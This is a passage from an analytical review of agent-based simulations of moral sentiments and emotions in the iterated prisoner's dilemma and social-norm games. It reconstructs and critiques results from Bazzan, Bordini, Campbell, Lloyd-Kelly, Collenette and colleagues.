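| Game | Partner | Altruist | Partner's move | Altruist's points after the fee | Partner's points after the fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Altruist from another group, first meeting | cooperates | cooperates | 2 | 2 |
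| 2 | Egoist from another group, first meeting | cooperates | defects | −1 | 4 |
| 3 | The same egoist again | defects | defects | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Egoist from its own group | cooperates | defects | −1 | 4 |
| 5 | The same egoist again | cooperates | defects | −1 | 4 |
| 6 | Altruist from its own group | cooperates | cooperates | 2 | 2 |

The egoist from another group can exploit this altruist once, while the egoist from its own group can do so every time they meet.

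### Three groups of four

In the main experiment, twelve agents play in three groups. Half of the agents are altruists and half are egoists, but they are unevenly spread:

| Group | Altruists | Egoists | Points over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 4 | 0 | Highest in the long run |
| G2 | 2 | 2 | Intermediate |
| G3 | 0 | 4 | Fast start, then no further growth |

Bazzan and colleagues ran the simulation 50 times and plotted the average for each group. They do not list final scores, so the order of the groups is clearer than how much they differ.

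The all-egoist group does very well at first, because altruists from the other two groups start by cooperating with its members, who take 5 points each time. Once the altruists retaliate, the egoists get only 1 point from each game and have to spend 1 point to play the next, so the group's curve flattens.

The paper explains the flat line by saying that selfishness has ruined the egoists' reputation. But the rules it describes give altruists no way to warn each other. If each altruist keeps its own record of its partners, as in the example above, it stops cooperating with an egoist only after losing a point to that egoist, so an egoist has a bad reputation only among its former victims.

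Bazzan and colleagues say the all-altruist group does best because members who are doing well make up for the failures of others, which keeps the group out of bankruptcy. The rule for poor and wealthy partners could have this effect. However, the paper does not report how often agents went bankrupt or how often a wealthy altruist gave up points to a poor one, so we cannot tell from the curves alone how much this help contributed.

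### Egoists who did better than their altruistic neighbours

Bazzan and colleagues also plotted individual agents' scores. They distinguished altruists in the all-altruist group, altruists in the mixed group, egoists in the mixed group and egoists in the all-egoist group, because an agent's score depended on its companions as well as its own type.

Within the mixed group, the egoists did better than the altruists, which the paper describes as unexpected. It attributes this to the generosity of the altruists, whom the egoists in their group can count on to keep cooperating for the sake of the group's welfare. The rules support this explanation, since in a typical game between the two, the egoist gains 4 points and the altruist loses 1, and the altruist will usually cooperate again next time.

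The paper adds that the egoists still harm everyone in their group, including themselves, since all four members would do better if the egoists "would stop being rational fools". The evidence is that members of the all-altruist group earn more than either type does in the mixed group.

That comparison shows what would happen if both egoists became altruists at once. It does not show that either would gain by changing alone, because an agent that did so would start losing points to the remaining egoist. The mixed group may therefore face a social dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all were altruists but each prefers the others to be the altruists.

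### Changing the share of egoists

Bazzan and colleagues also varied the number of groups, the number of agents and the share of egoists. They had no room to print the graphs, but they summarise the results in three statements:

- The more egoists there are in the society, the fewer points all its agents together collect in a given time.
- The more egoists there are in a group, the faster the group collects points at first and the worse it does eventually.
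- The smaller the percentage of egoists in a mixed group, the better each egoist does.

The first two results extend the pattern of the main experiment. The third comes from the altruists' generosity, which also let egoists outscore them. An egoist surrounded by altruists has more partners who tolerate it and fewer who defect on it. The paper notes that some quantitative details of the third result still needed investigation.

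The third result, that egoists do best where they are rare, seems to conflict with the paper's heading for its findings, "To Be Good Pays Off". The paper does not say whether a single egoist among three altruists would earn more or less than a member of an all-altruist group. If it earned more, being good would benefit the group but not the individual deciding whether to be good.

Egoists also cannot act on this advantage in the simulation, because each agent keeps the same type and group throughout. Agents do not imitate successful neighbours, move to better groups or leave offspring. A group of altruists therefore remains all-altruist, no matter how much one member would gain by defecting.

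In their abstract, Bazzan and colleagues nonetheless conclude that rational behaviour in the usual game-theoretic sense is not the best attitude in the long run, either for the individual or for the group. Their results directly support this for the group. Whether it holds for the individual depends on which agents are compared, because altruists did best in groups made up entirely of altruists, but did worse than the egoists in mixed groups.

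The paper ends with plans for further versions. In one, agents would no longer receive a point when they ran out, and their scores could fall below zero. Fewer agents would also play at each step. Bazzan and colleagues report that the society is wealthier when more agents play in each step, because each game is an opportunity to do business. They also planned to let agents learn the characters of others and eventually refuse to deal with them, as Ridley says people do. An altruist could then have avoided the egoists in its own group, which the 1997 rules did not allow.

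### What the sequels claimed

The same three researchers presented *Moral Sentiments in Multi-agent Systems* at a workshop in 1998 and published it the following year. The paper covers a larger set of simulations, in which they varied the conditions and parameters to represent societies of different types and compositions. They then compared the results to draw lessons.

They also stated their main claim more carefully. They now said it was well understood that short-sighted, selfish agents do well at first but then ruin their chances among reciprocators, agents that return what they receive. Tit-for-tat is enough to produce that result. Their new claim was that agents more generous than reciprocators benefit their group "without compromising too much their individual performance". In 1997 they had written that selfishness was worse for the individual as well as for the group. The later wording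 allows for the possibility that generous agents may do less well themselves, which fits the results from the mixed group better.

In other respects, Bazzan, Bordini and Campbell broadened their claims, arguing that giving agents "suitably-chosen emotions" can have a decisive impact on multi-agent systems. This qualification matters because it leaves the choice of emotion to the designer.

They also argued that researchers should re-examine some common notions of agent autonomy. In computer science, an autonomous agent is roughly one that decides for itself how to pursue its own goals. An altruist in the 1997 model does not quite fit this description. It chooses its own moves, but when it cooperates with a poor partner it knows will defect, it gives up its own points to improve that partner's position. The partner's welfare could be seen as one of the altruist's goals, or its attachment to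 the group could be seen as a limit on its independence. In either case, a definition of autonomy that considers each agent separately leaves out the ties to others that affect its behaviour.

The paper connects this work to Bordini's earlier project on agents that migrate between societies of agents. In 1995, Bordini and Campbell had proposed an "anthropological approach" to how agents adapt, and Bordini wrote his doctoral thesis at University College London on the subject, *Contributions to an Anthropological Approach to the Cultural Adaptation of Migrant Agents* (1998). The 1997 rules suggest one reason why sentiments might matter to a migrant. An altruist that moved to a new society would be an outsider, so the altruists there would play tit-for-tat with it and would not help it when it was poor. To receive their generosity it would need to join one of their groups, and to behave like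 them it would need to start caring about that group. The 1997 experiment does not test any of this, because its agents never change groups.

*Moral Sentiments in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma and in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bordini, Bazzan and colleagues, 2000), a further version with Rosa Vicari as a fourth author, appeared in the Brazilian Electronic Journal of Economics in June 2000. It repeats the claims of the 1999 paper almost word for word, including the ones about suitably chosen emotions and autonomy, but its summary no longer puts moral sentiments in quotation marks. According to the paper, Bazzan and Bordini had by then joined Vicari at the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul, while Campbell was still in London.

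Bazzan and Bordini then moved from a single fixed rule to a general framework for simulating agents with emotions, which they presented at a conference on autonomous agents in Montreal in 2001. Their experiments again used the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a 2002 book chapter, Bazzan, Bordini and Campbell studied the evolution of agents with moral sentiments, which the 1997 model had left open because its agent types were fixed.

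A 2002 simulation extended the approach from the prisoner's dilemma to social norms. It built on work by Castelfranchi, Conte and Mario Paolucci, who had simulated agents that could obey or break a norm, and added several types of emotion that affected whether the agents complied. Different emotions gave the agents different priorities. This made them selective, which improved their performance compared with earlier simulations. The emotions came from a detailed model of how emotions arise and could lead an agent to comply in one case but not in another, rather than simply standing for cooperation with the agent's own group.

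### How later researchers place the model

Later researchers mostly cite this work as an early way of building a moral or emotional disposition into an agent. Lloyd-Kelly (2014), in *Modelling Emotions and Simulating their Effects on Social Interactions in Agent Systems*, surveys nine implemented emotion models, including Bazzan and Bordini's. He then simulates anger, gratitude, admiration and hope, also using the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

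*Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024) cites the 1999 paper as one of several models that "predispose agents to specific moral principles". It contrasts these models with recent work in which researchers express a moral principle as an extra term in an agent's reward, and the agent learns from that reward how to act on the principle.

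## What in the Bazzan, Bordini and Campbell results is due to the sentiments

An altruist in the 1997 simulation differs from an egoist in two ways. It plays tit-for-tat with outsiders, and it cooperates with members of its own group almost regardless of what they do. Only the second rule represents a moral sentiment. The experiment always compared agents that followed both rules with agents that followed neither, so either rule could explain why the all-altruist group came out ahead. The rules are simple enough that we can separate their effects by hand.

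### A reconstruction of the 1997 scores

The calculations below apply the published rules but do not appear in the 1997 paper. They assume that each of the twelve agents is equally likely to meet any of the other eleven and a tit-for-tat player remembers each partner separately. They leave out bankruptcy and the exception for poor altruists who meet wealthy ones, so an altruist always cooperates within its group. All points are net of the fee: 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 4 for exploiting a cooperator and −1 for being exploited.

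Take an altruist in the mixed group, G2. Five of its eleven possible partners are altruists, one in its own group and four in G1, and a game with any of them brings 2 points. The four egoists in G3 bring nothing once tit-for-tat has begun to retaliate. The two egoists in its own group cost it 1 point at every meeting. In the long run it therefore gains (10 − 2)/11, or 8/11 of a point per game. The same method gives the other rows:

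| Agent | Lasting sources of points | Long-run gain per game | One-off total from first meetings with outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist in G1 (all altruists) | 2 from each of 5 altruists | 10/11 | −6 |
| Altruist in G2 (mixed) | 2 from each of 5 altruists, −1 from each of 2 egoists | 8/11 | −4 |
| Egoist in G2 (mixed) | 4 from each of 2 altruists | 8/11 | +16 |
| Egoist in G3 (all egoists) | none | 0 | +24 |

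The last column covers the period before retaliation, when each egoist exploits each altruist from another group exactly once.

These figures reproduce the published order of the groups and explain why egoists outscored altruists in the mixed group. Both types gain points at the same rate there, but the egoists gained 16 points from first meetings while the altruists lost 4, so the egoists stay 20 points ahead. The G1 altruists start 22 points behind these egoists but gain on them by 2/11 of a point per game, so they draw level after 121 games and then pass them. The plot of group scores that Bazzan and colleagues published covers about that many games.

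The all-egoist group's line is flat only because the fee equals the payoff for mutual defection. With no fee, the line would keep rising by a point per game, and with a fee of 2 it would fall. The differences between the groups would be the same whatever the fee. The "catastrophic effect" that Bazzan and colleagues saw in groups without altruists therefore appears because of the fee, although the all-egoist group would still come last with no fee.

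The same method shows how a single egoist among three altruists would do, which the 1997 paper left open. If G2 had that composition, its egoist would gain 12/11 per game. Each altruist in G1 would gain the same amount, but the egoist's first meetings would keep it permanently 21 points ahead of them. Bordini's doctoral thesis, *Contributions to an Anthropological Approach to the Cultural Adaptation of Migrant Agents*, confirms that egoists in mixed groups sometimes had the best scores of all when there were very few of them.

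### The same society with plain tit-for-tat

One can isolate the effect of the sentiment by removing it and keeping everything else the same. The altruists would then play tit-for-tat with everyone, including members of their own group.

| | Altruists generous within the group | Altruists play tit-for-tat with everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Altruist in G1 | 10/11 | 10/11 |
| Altruist in G2 | 8/11 | 10/11 |
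| Egoist in G2 | 8/11 | 0 |
| Egoist in G3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total for the four members of G2 | 32/11 | 20/11 |

The all-altruist group does exactly as well without the sentiment. Its members never defect on one another first, so they make the same moves whether they act generously or play tit-for-tat. The group's success, which was the main evidence in 1997 that being good benefits agents, comes from reciprocity.

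The sentiment does raise the total in the mixed group, by 60 per cent. The egoists get all of that increase, and part of their gain comes from the altruists.

The 1997 paper contains no such comparison, but the thesis does. Bordini points out that if the altruists played tit-for-tat within the mixed group, the group's score would be exactly the average of the all-altruist and all-egoist groups' scores. That agrees with the table, since half of 10/11 is 5/11 per member, or 20/11 for four. He uses this average as a benchmark and shows that the mixed group beats it. He also writes that reciprocity is "ultimately the reason" for the earlier conclusions about altruists overtaking egoists. He claims that generosity improves the group's performance by more than it reduces the altruists' own.

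His claim is correct for these payoffs but not for every prisoner's dilemma. An altruist and an egoist together get 5 points when the altruist cooperates and 2 when both defect. If mutual defection paid 2.6 points each instead of 1, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but the pair would get 5.2 points by defecting, so generosity towards egoists would lower the group's total.

The benefit also shrinks when members of a group rarely meet. With fifteen groups of four, five groups of each kind, an agent has 59 possible partners, and only three are from its own group. By the same arithmetic, the sentiment then raises a mixed group's total by about 10 per cent instead of 60. In the thesis's simulations with fifteen groups, the mixed groups were indeed much closer to the benchmark.

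### How the wealth rule limits the subsidy

The full rule lets a poor altruist defect on a wealthy member of its group. If the wealthy partner is an egoist, both defect and get 0, whereas the altruist would otherwise lose points and the egoist would gain them. Suppose this happens in a share f of the meetings between altruists and egoists in G2. Altruists there gain (8 + 2f)/11 per game, egoists gain (8 − 8f)/11, and the group's total is (32 − 12f)/11. Even a small f lets the altruists catch up. If f is one in ten, they make up the egoists' 20-point lead in 220 games, and if f is one half, they do so in 44.

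If the wealthy partner is another altruist, the poor one gets 5 points and the wealthy one 0, when they could have had 3 each. This evens out their scores, but the pair gets 5 points instead of 6. The thesis acknowledges that the rule slightly reduces the total compared with always cooperating.

The rule probably made almost no difference in the 1997 simulation. Bazzan and colleagues classified agents by their average score over the whole run, and after 200 steps a lead of 20 points comes to only a tenth of a point per step. The thesis tested this method in its Long Memory society, where nearly every agent ended up in the medium state and the exception hardly ever applied. The altruists there always cooperated within their groups. This also suggests that wealthy members rarely helped poor ones, although the 1997 paper credits such help with keeping the altruist group out of bankruptcy.

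Bordini then shortened the memory to the last ten steps, so that a run of bad luck could make an agent poor. In one version, Fair Shares, each group's thresholds depended on the gap between its richest and poorest members. The altruists in the mixed group now did better than the egoists, and the group's curve had much the same shape as before. In the society where altruists used the exception most, they overtook the egoists sooner, as the formula predicts. The Long Memory society collected up to nine times as many points in total as the others when 60 per cent of agents played at each step, but far fewer when 80 per cent did. The arithmetic above does not explain that reversal.

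### Would the generous agents survive selection?

Since agents in the 1997 model never change type, the results do not show whether generosity would last if successful agents multiplied. Biologists divide this question in two. Selection within groups favours whichever members do best compared with their neighbours, and selection between groups favours the members of groups that do well as a whole. *The Price equation program* measures both in a single formula, in which p is the share of altruists in a group and w is the group's average success relative to the population:

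change in the average share = Cov(w, p) + E(w · Δp)

*The Price equation program* (2018) interprets the covariance term as selection between groups, which is positive when groups with more altruists do better. The other term averages the changes within groups, giving more weight to more successful groups. *Cooperation in Microbial Populations* (2019) explains that when cooperators are at a disadvantage within their groups, cooperation spreads only if the effect between groups is larger.

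Suppose the agents play 110 games each and then leave offspring in proportion to their points. In the reconstruction, each altruist earns 94 points in G1 and 76 in G2, while each egoist earns 96 in G2 and 24 in G3. The altruists' share falls from 50 to 44 per cent in G2, the mixed group, but rises from 50 to about 65 per cent in the whole society, because G1 leaves many more offspring than G3. Selection between groups adds 17 percentage points to the altruists' share, and selection within groups subtracts 2 to 3.

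Repeating this with plain tit-for-tat undermines the apparent success of moral sentiments. Every altruist then has 94 points and every egoist 24, and the altruists' share rises to about 80 per cent. The generous society is richer, with 816 points in total against 708, but the extra points help egoists to multiply.

The generous agents would also have to compete with more selective ones. An agent that plays tit-for-tat with outsiders but always defects within its own group could gain 16/11 per game in either G1 or G2, more than any agent in the original experiment, because it exploits its group's generosity while still benefiting from reciprocity with outsiders. Full egoism does less well in the mixed group. If one of its two egoists had been an altruist from the start, that agent would have gained 1 point per game instead of 8/11, because the altruists in G1 would have cooperated with it.

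Bordini planned to test the strategy in an evolutionary simulation and wrote that fitness would have to be assigned to groups, not individuals. He acknowledged that this conflicts with the gene-centred view of evolution, but thought that cultural groups might sometimes compete this way. However, if every member of a group leaves the same number of offspring, egoists gain nothing from exploiting their neighbours. Such a test would therefore assume away selection within groups, which is the main threat to generosity.

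### What the programmers supplied

The programmers decided which agents would be generous, and nothing in the simulation can make an altruist less generous. The model therefore cannot explain why anyone has a moral sentiment. The abstract of the thesis nevertheless claims that altruism in autonomous agents "can only be coherently obtained" by modelling emotions. Bordini's reason is a philosophical reply to Mark d'Inverno and Michael Luck, who had argued that autonomous agents are necessarily selfish because they adopt another agent's goal only to satisfy a motive of their own. Bordini answers that an agent moved by emotion can act for others without a selfish motive and still be autonomous. His simulation can't settle this dispute, because agents simply instructed to cooperate with group members would get the same scores.

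The programmers also gave the agents knowledge of who belongs to which group. Animals and people have to work this out, and others may deceive them. *Perception without Self-Matching in Conditional Tag Based Cooperation* (2011) contrasts two ways of recognising kin. An individual can compare a partner's inherited marker with its own or, more plausibly according to the paper, learn cues from those it grew up with. Either method would give outsiders a reason to imitate the cues, just as dishonest people have a reason to imitate a blush. Altruists in the model also see how wealthy their partners are. If they had to judge wealth by appearances, a rich egoist could keep receiving their generosity by looking poorer.

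Bazzan and colleagues also wrote favouritism towards one's own group into their agents, but a model can produce it without assuming it. *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation* (2012) models people who judge outsiders by the reputation of their whole group, and searches exhaustively for the types of population that remain stable. In some of them everyone cooperates with everyone, while in others people cooperate only within their group.

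It is also doubtful whether the altruists' rule represents an emotion. Bordini says in a footnote that he uses the word "emotion" "just as a metaphor", as others do with "intelligence". Even as a metaphor, the rule fits compassion only loosely, because compassion responds to someone else's need, while a wealthy or medium altruist treats a poor partner exactly as it treats a rich one. The one exception is for an altruist that is poor itself, which may take points instead of giving them.

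### Sharing as insurance

The best defence of the model is that it tests what generosity does to a group, whatever its origin. One can study how a tax affects a town without explaining why the council introduced it. Bordini says he wanted to answer sceptics who might worry that agents with emotions would sometimes act against their own interests, as people do, by showing that the group would benefit even then. He compares such an agent to someone who secretly gives money to a homeless person and is worse off for it, while the city as a whole is better off. For an owner of all four agents in the mixed group, 32/11 is better than 20/11, whichever of them earned the points.

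The wealth rule can also be defended as insurance. Members who are doing well help those who have had bad luck, and may later need the same help themselves. The Maasai of East Africa have a similar custom called osotua. Its two rules, according to *Principles of cooperation across systems*, are that partners ask only when in need, and give when asked if they are able. A herder who has lost cattle to drought or theft can ask a partner for animals, and the gift creates no debt. *Common knowledge promotes risk pooling in an experimental economic game* contrasts this with esile, a Maasai loan that the borrower must repay with an animal of at least equal value. Tit-for-tat resembles esile because it makes cooperation depend on what the partner has done before.

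Aktipis and colleagues simulated osotua, in which help is based on need, between pairs of partners whose herds suffered random disasters. According to *Node Survival in Networks under Correlated Attacks*, more herds survived under the osotua rules than with no gifts or with random gifts. *Cooperation in an Uncertain World* builds on that model and finds that transfers based on need do better than keeping accounts when conditions are volatile. This result is better evidence than the 1997 experiment that generosity outperforms reciprocity, because it compares the two directly and measures survival.

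Insurance is valuable only if running out does serious harm, as it does to a herder with too few cattle to rebuild a herd. In the 1997 simulation, a bankrupt agent receives one point, slightly more than the 10/11 that an altruist in G1 gains from an average game. In the later versions, agents can go into debt and keep playing. Being poor does an agent no lasting harm in either case, so the simulations cannot show what the insurance is worth. Each time a wealthy altruist helps a poor one, it gives up 3 points and its partner gains 2, a net loss of one point. That loss may be reasonable if it prevents ruin, but nothing in these simulations offsets it. Bordini suggested that future versions should penalise societies with poor members, which would make preventing poverty worthwhile.

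## Simulations in which emotions arise from events: anger, gratitude and mood

An altruist in the 1997 simulation is always generous to its group, whatever the group does to it. But people's feelings change with what happens to them. Later simulations, including Bazzan and Bordini's 2001 framework, tried to capture this by letting events produce the emotions.

### How an event becomes an emotion

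Most psychologists who study the causes of emotion work with appraisal theory, which holds that an emotion follows from how a person evaluates an event against their own goals. A cancelled meeting can annoy someone who travelled to attend it and relieve someone who had not prepared. Staller and Petta list the questions on which most versions of the theory agree, including whether the event was expected, whether it helps or obstructs the person's goals, who caused it, whether the person can cope with it, and whether it breaks a norm. The emotion depends on the answers. For example, a broken norm leads to guilt or shame if the person broke it, and to anger or contempt if someone else did. The emotion then produces an impulse, such as the urge to attack, which the person may act on or suppress.

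Programmers often use the model of emotions that Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins published in 1988, known as the OCC model. It arranges 22 emotions in a hierarchy by what triggers them. Gratitude, for example, combines approval of what someone did with pleasure at the result, and anger combines disapproval with displeasure. The model is easy to program because it describes when emotions arise and what they lead to, but leaves open how a mind produces them.

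Few simulations use more than three or four of the 22 emotions. Lloyd-Kelly, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Emotion as an Enabler of Co-operation* (2012), argue that a small set lets a programmer model each emotion and its distinct role faithfully. A small set also makes the results easier to interpret, since an experimenter who adds ten emotions at once can't tell which ones changed the outcome.

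### Hunger against conscience

Staller and Petta added emotions to a simulation of social norms that Rosaria Conte and Cristiano Castelfranchi had published in 1995. Fifty agents look for 25 items of food on a ten-by-ten grid. Eating an item adds 20 points to an agent's strength, and each step subtracts 1. Eating takes two turns, during which a hungry neighbour can attack. The stronger agent gets the food, and both lose 4 points. Under a "finder-keeper" norm, food next to an agent at the start belongs to that agent, and others should not attack it while it eats.

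In the original study, an agent either always obeyed the norm or always ignored it. Staller and Petta wanted agents that would sometimes obey and sometimes not, as people do. In their version, an agent's hunger is 8,000 minus its strength, and seeing a neighbour eat gives it an impulse to attack equal to its hunger. If the neighbour owns the food, the agent subtracts from this impulse a fixed number, its concern for the norm, which stands for an emotion such as guilt or shame. If the result is negative, it does not attack. An agent with a strength of 2,500 has a hunger of 5,500, so it attacks an owner if its norm concern is 5,000 and refrains if it is 6,000.

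Staller and Petta varied the norm concern from 0 to 8,000. These are some of the averages after 2,000 turns:

| Norm concern | Attacks | Average strength | Inequality (standard deviation of strength) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,308 | 4,020 | 1,722 |
| 4,000 | 8,431 | 4,290 | 1,571 |
| 6,000 | 5,070 | 5,018 | 1,467 |
| 7,000 | 3,289 | 5,408 | 1,413 |
| 8,000 | 1,482 | 5,955 | 418 |

With a stronger conscience, agents fought less and were better fed. Inequality barely fell until the last increase in conscience, when it dropped by more than two thirds. Agents begin with a strength of only 40, so their hunger of 7,960 outweighs even a norm concern of 7,000. They attack owners until they reach a strength of 1,000, and those that win these early fights stay ahead after the attacks stop.

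The emotion in this model restrains another impulse, which generosity in the 1997 work did not do. But the arithmetic amounts to a simple rule that an agent attacks owners until its strength passes 8,000 minus the norm concern. The agents in each run also shared the same norm concern, so the experiment shows what conscience does for a whole society, but not how a conscientious agent would fare among aggressive ones.

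### Anger and gratitude as counters

Lloyd-Kelly, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, at the University of Liverpool, used the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs. Their agents ignore the points they score and choose moves using counts of two emotions, anger and gratitude. Every defection by the partner adds one to anger, and every cooperation adds one to gratitude. The agent switches to defection when anger reaches a threshold, and to cooperation when gratitude reaches its own threshold. A count that reaches its threshold goes back to zero.

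Each threshold can be 1, 2 or 3, which gives nine characters. Later Liverpool papers gave them names:

| | Grateful after 1 cooperation | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Angry after 1 defection** | Responsive | Active | Distrustful |
| **After 2** | Accepting | Impartial | Non-accepting |
| **After 3** | Trustful | Passive | Stubborn |

The defections that make an agent angry need not be consecutive. A Trustful agent retaliates at the third defection, no matter how many rounds of cooperation have passed since the first two.

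Responsive and Trustful behave differently against Tester, a program from Axelrod's tournaments that looks for partners it can exploit. Tester defects in the first round and, if its partner cooperated, then defects every third round. Both emotional agents start by cooperating. In the table, C stands for cooperation and D for defection.

| Round | Tester | Responsive | Its points | Trustful | Its points | Trustful's anger afterwards |
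|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | C | 0 | C | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | C | D | 5 | C | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | C | C | 3 | C | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | D | C | 0 | C | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | C | D | 5 | C | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | C | C | 3 | C | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | D | C | 0 | C | 0 | 3, back to 0 |
| 8 | C | D | 5 | D | 5 | 0 |
| 9 | C | C | 3 | C | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **24** | | **20** | |

Tester also gets 24 points from Responsive, but it gets 30 from Trustful. Continued for 200 rounds, this pattern gives exactly the scores that Lloyd-Kelly and colleagues published. They matched each character with six fixed strategies, including one that chooses at random and Joss, which plays tit-for-tat but defects at random a tenth of the time. These are the average scores over 200 rounds for the two characters, again starting with cooperation:

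| Opponent | Responsive | Opponent's score | Trustful | Opponent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 199 | 204 | 197 | 212 |
| Always cooperates | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Random | 449 | 451 | 372 | 630 |
| Tit-for-tat | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Tester | 533 | 533 | 443 | 668 |
| Joss | 228 | 233 | 449 | 523 |

Over all six matches, Trustful and its opponents scored a combined 5,896 points, the most of any character, compared with 5,231 for Responsive and its opponents. Lloyd-Kelly and colleagues conclude that tolerance raises the combined score but lowers the tolerant agent's own, by two points for every point the pair gains. That ratio holds against Tester, where Trustful gives up 90 points and the pair gains 45, but not against the random player, where Trustful gives up 77 and the pair gains 103.

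Against Joss, Responsive answers each stray defection, and the two soon defect on each other permanently. Trustful ignores most of these defections and scores nearly twice as much as Responsive does. This gain alone puts Trustful's own total over the six matches slightly ahead of Responsive's, by 2,662 to 2,609. With fewer partners like Joss and more like Tester, Trustful would have finished behind.

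The first move matters a great deal. A Trustful agent gets only 400 points in total with Tester if it starts by defecting, compared with 1,111 if it starts by cooperating. Tester responds to the opening defection by playing tit-for-tat, so both keep defecting and neither gives the other a reason for gratitude.

### What the names add to tit-for-tat

An agent whose two thresholds are both 1 becomes angry after any defection and grateful after any cooperation, so it always copies its partner's last move. If it also starts by cooperating, it plays tit-for-tat. Replicating tit-for-tat was one of Lloyd-Kelly and colleagues' aims, and they showed that this agent and tit-for-tat got the same score in each of five games against the random player and in each of five against Joss.

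The other characters are variants of the same strategy. Raising the anger threshold makes an agent slower to retaliate, and raising the gratitude threshold makes it slower to forgive. Game theorists had already studied such variants, including "tit-for-two-tats", which retaliates only after two defections in a row. Collenette, Atkinson and colleagues acknowledge in *The Effect of Mobility and Emotion on Interactions in Multi-Agent Systems* (2016) that the characters are closely related to a known class of strategies based on tit-for-tat, and say that earlier work did not link those strategies to psychological traits.

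So one can object that the model renames known strategies. Lloyd-Kelly and colleagues reply that their agent reaches its decision in a different way. They say that Axelrod's programs base decisions on past, present and future payoffs, while their agent merely reacts, which takes little computation. This distinguishes the agent from programs that plan ahead, but not from tit-for-tat, which also ignores payoffs and needs to remember only one move. They suggest that a tit-for-tat player could work out its partner's move from its own score, but it doesn't need to, because it can observe the move directly.

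They also say that their agents cooperate without reference to history, although a count of past defections is a short record of history. In *Developing Co-operation Through Simulated Emotional Behaviour* (2012), Lloyd-Kelly, Atkinson and Bench-Capon say more carefully that history determines the agent's present state and the agent discards the details.

The emotional vocabulary has some use because it separates tolerance from responsiveness, which suggests a grid of strategies to compare and further emotions to add. But it leaves out most of appraisal theory. The agents' anger is only a counter, and it rises as much when a partner defects by accident or for a good reason as when the partner betrays them. An agent that could distinguish these cases would do something that neither tit-for-tat nor its variants can do.

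### Admiration, and partners who move away

In their second 2012 paper, Lloyd-Kelly and colleagues added admiration, which leads agents to copy the character of a more successful agent. They placed 338 agents on a grid, where each played with its neighbours, compared scores after five rounds, and eventually copied whichever agent had done best. When most agents began by defecting, tolerant and responsive characters spread. When 90 per cent began by cooperating, intolerant characters did better, because there were few defectors to win over and tolerance only let those defectors take more.

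These neighbours played each other for 500 rounds. Joe Collenette and colleagues, also at Liverpool, gave the same characters to simulated robots that wander around an arena and play one round whenever two of them come close. Each robot keeps separate counts of anger and gratitude for every other robot. Trustful did worst here, because two robots that met played only 3.4 rounds together on average, and a Trustful robot could be exploited in all of them before it became angry. Active did well in both of the arenas they tried. It retaliates after one defection but needs two cooperations before it cooperates in return, so it gains from generous strangers and loses little to selfish ones.

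In *Environmental effects on simulated emotional and moody agents* (2017), Collenette, Atkinson and colleagues then compared four arenas with equal floor space. The Distrustful character did best in two of them, Stubborn in one, and Responsive in the fourth, where obstacles divided the robots into small groups that met often.

They also proved what happens when two emotional agents keep meeting. If both start with the same move, they repeat it for ever. If one cooperates and the other defects, the result depends on which emotion comes first. Let A be the cooperator's anger threshold and G the defector's gratitude threshold:

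- If G is smaller than A, the defector becomes grateful first, and both cooperate from then on.
- If A is smaller than G, the cooperator becomes angry first, and both defect from then on.
- If they are equal, both switch at once and exchange roles, and the same comparison starts again with their other two thresholds.

When both comparisons end in a tie, the two agents swap roles forever, as two tit-for-tat players do after an accidental defection. Across the nine characters, pairs that start with different moves are as likely to settle on defection as on cooperation. This explains why anger and gratitude did little to change the level of cooperation among the robots, which stayed roughly where the experimenters had set it at the start.

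### Mood

Mood was supposed to change it. Psychologists distinguish an emotion, which is brief and directed at someone or something, from a mood, which lasts longer and has no particular object. Collenette, Atkinson and colleagues, in *Modelling Mood in Co-operative Emotional Agents* (2016), represent mood as a number between 0 and 100 that can override the agent's anger and gratitude:

| Mood | What the agent does |
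|---|---|
| Above 90 | Cooperates with everyone |
| 70 to 90 | Cooperates with strangers, follows its emotions with others |
| 30 to 70 | Starts with its own fixed first move, then follows its emotions |
| 10 to 30 | Defects on strangers, follows its emotions with others |
| Below 10 | Defects on everyone |

They support these choices with psychological research, including a finding that depressed patients defect more often in the prisoner's dilemma. They also say they use emotions and mood to avoid heavy computation.

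After each game the agent updates its mood. Let m be its old mood, p the points it has just received, μ its own average and μ′ its partner's average. The new mood is:

m + (p − μ) + (μ − α · |μ − μ′|), where α = (100 − m)/100

The first bracket is meant to raise an agent's mood when it has done better than usual and lower it after a bad game. The second applies Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequality aversion, with equal weight on being ahead and being behind. The weight α is larger when the agent's mood is low.

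The agent's own average is subtracted once and added once, so it cancels, leaving m + p − α · |μ − μ′|. An agent's mood therefore rises by all the points it receives, less a penalty for inequality, whether or not the game went better than usual. If two agents with equal averages and moods of 50 always defect on each other, each gains one point of mood per game. After 41 games, both are above 90 and start to cooperate with everyone. If they had cooperated from the start, they would have reached that level in 14 games.

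By this arithmetic, a population of moody agents will drift towards unconditional cooperation almost regardless of what its members do. The experiments agree. With 108 robots, Collenette and colleagues report these average points per game, where 3 would mean that everyone always cooperates:

| Arena | Emotions only | Emotions and mood |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 2.05 | 2.74 |
| Regular grid of corridors | 2.03 | 2.72 |
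| Corridors with shortcuts | 2.02 | 2.62 |
| Random obstacles | 1.94 | 2.47 |

Cooperation grew fastest when the robots started in a high mood, but it also grew when they started in a low one. Collenette and colleagues attribute the growth to mood, and their comparison supports that.

But adding mood loses some of the simplicity that Lloyd-Kelly and colleagues had claimed for emotional agents. A moody agent must track its points and ask its partner for an average score, and the experimenters made all the robots answer truthfully.

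### Defectors among the moody agents

To see whether this cooperation would last, Collenette and colleagues mixed 63 moody robots with 43, 63 or 83 that always defect. Through admiration, a moody robot could become a pure defector. The averages for the 2017 version were:

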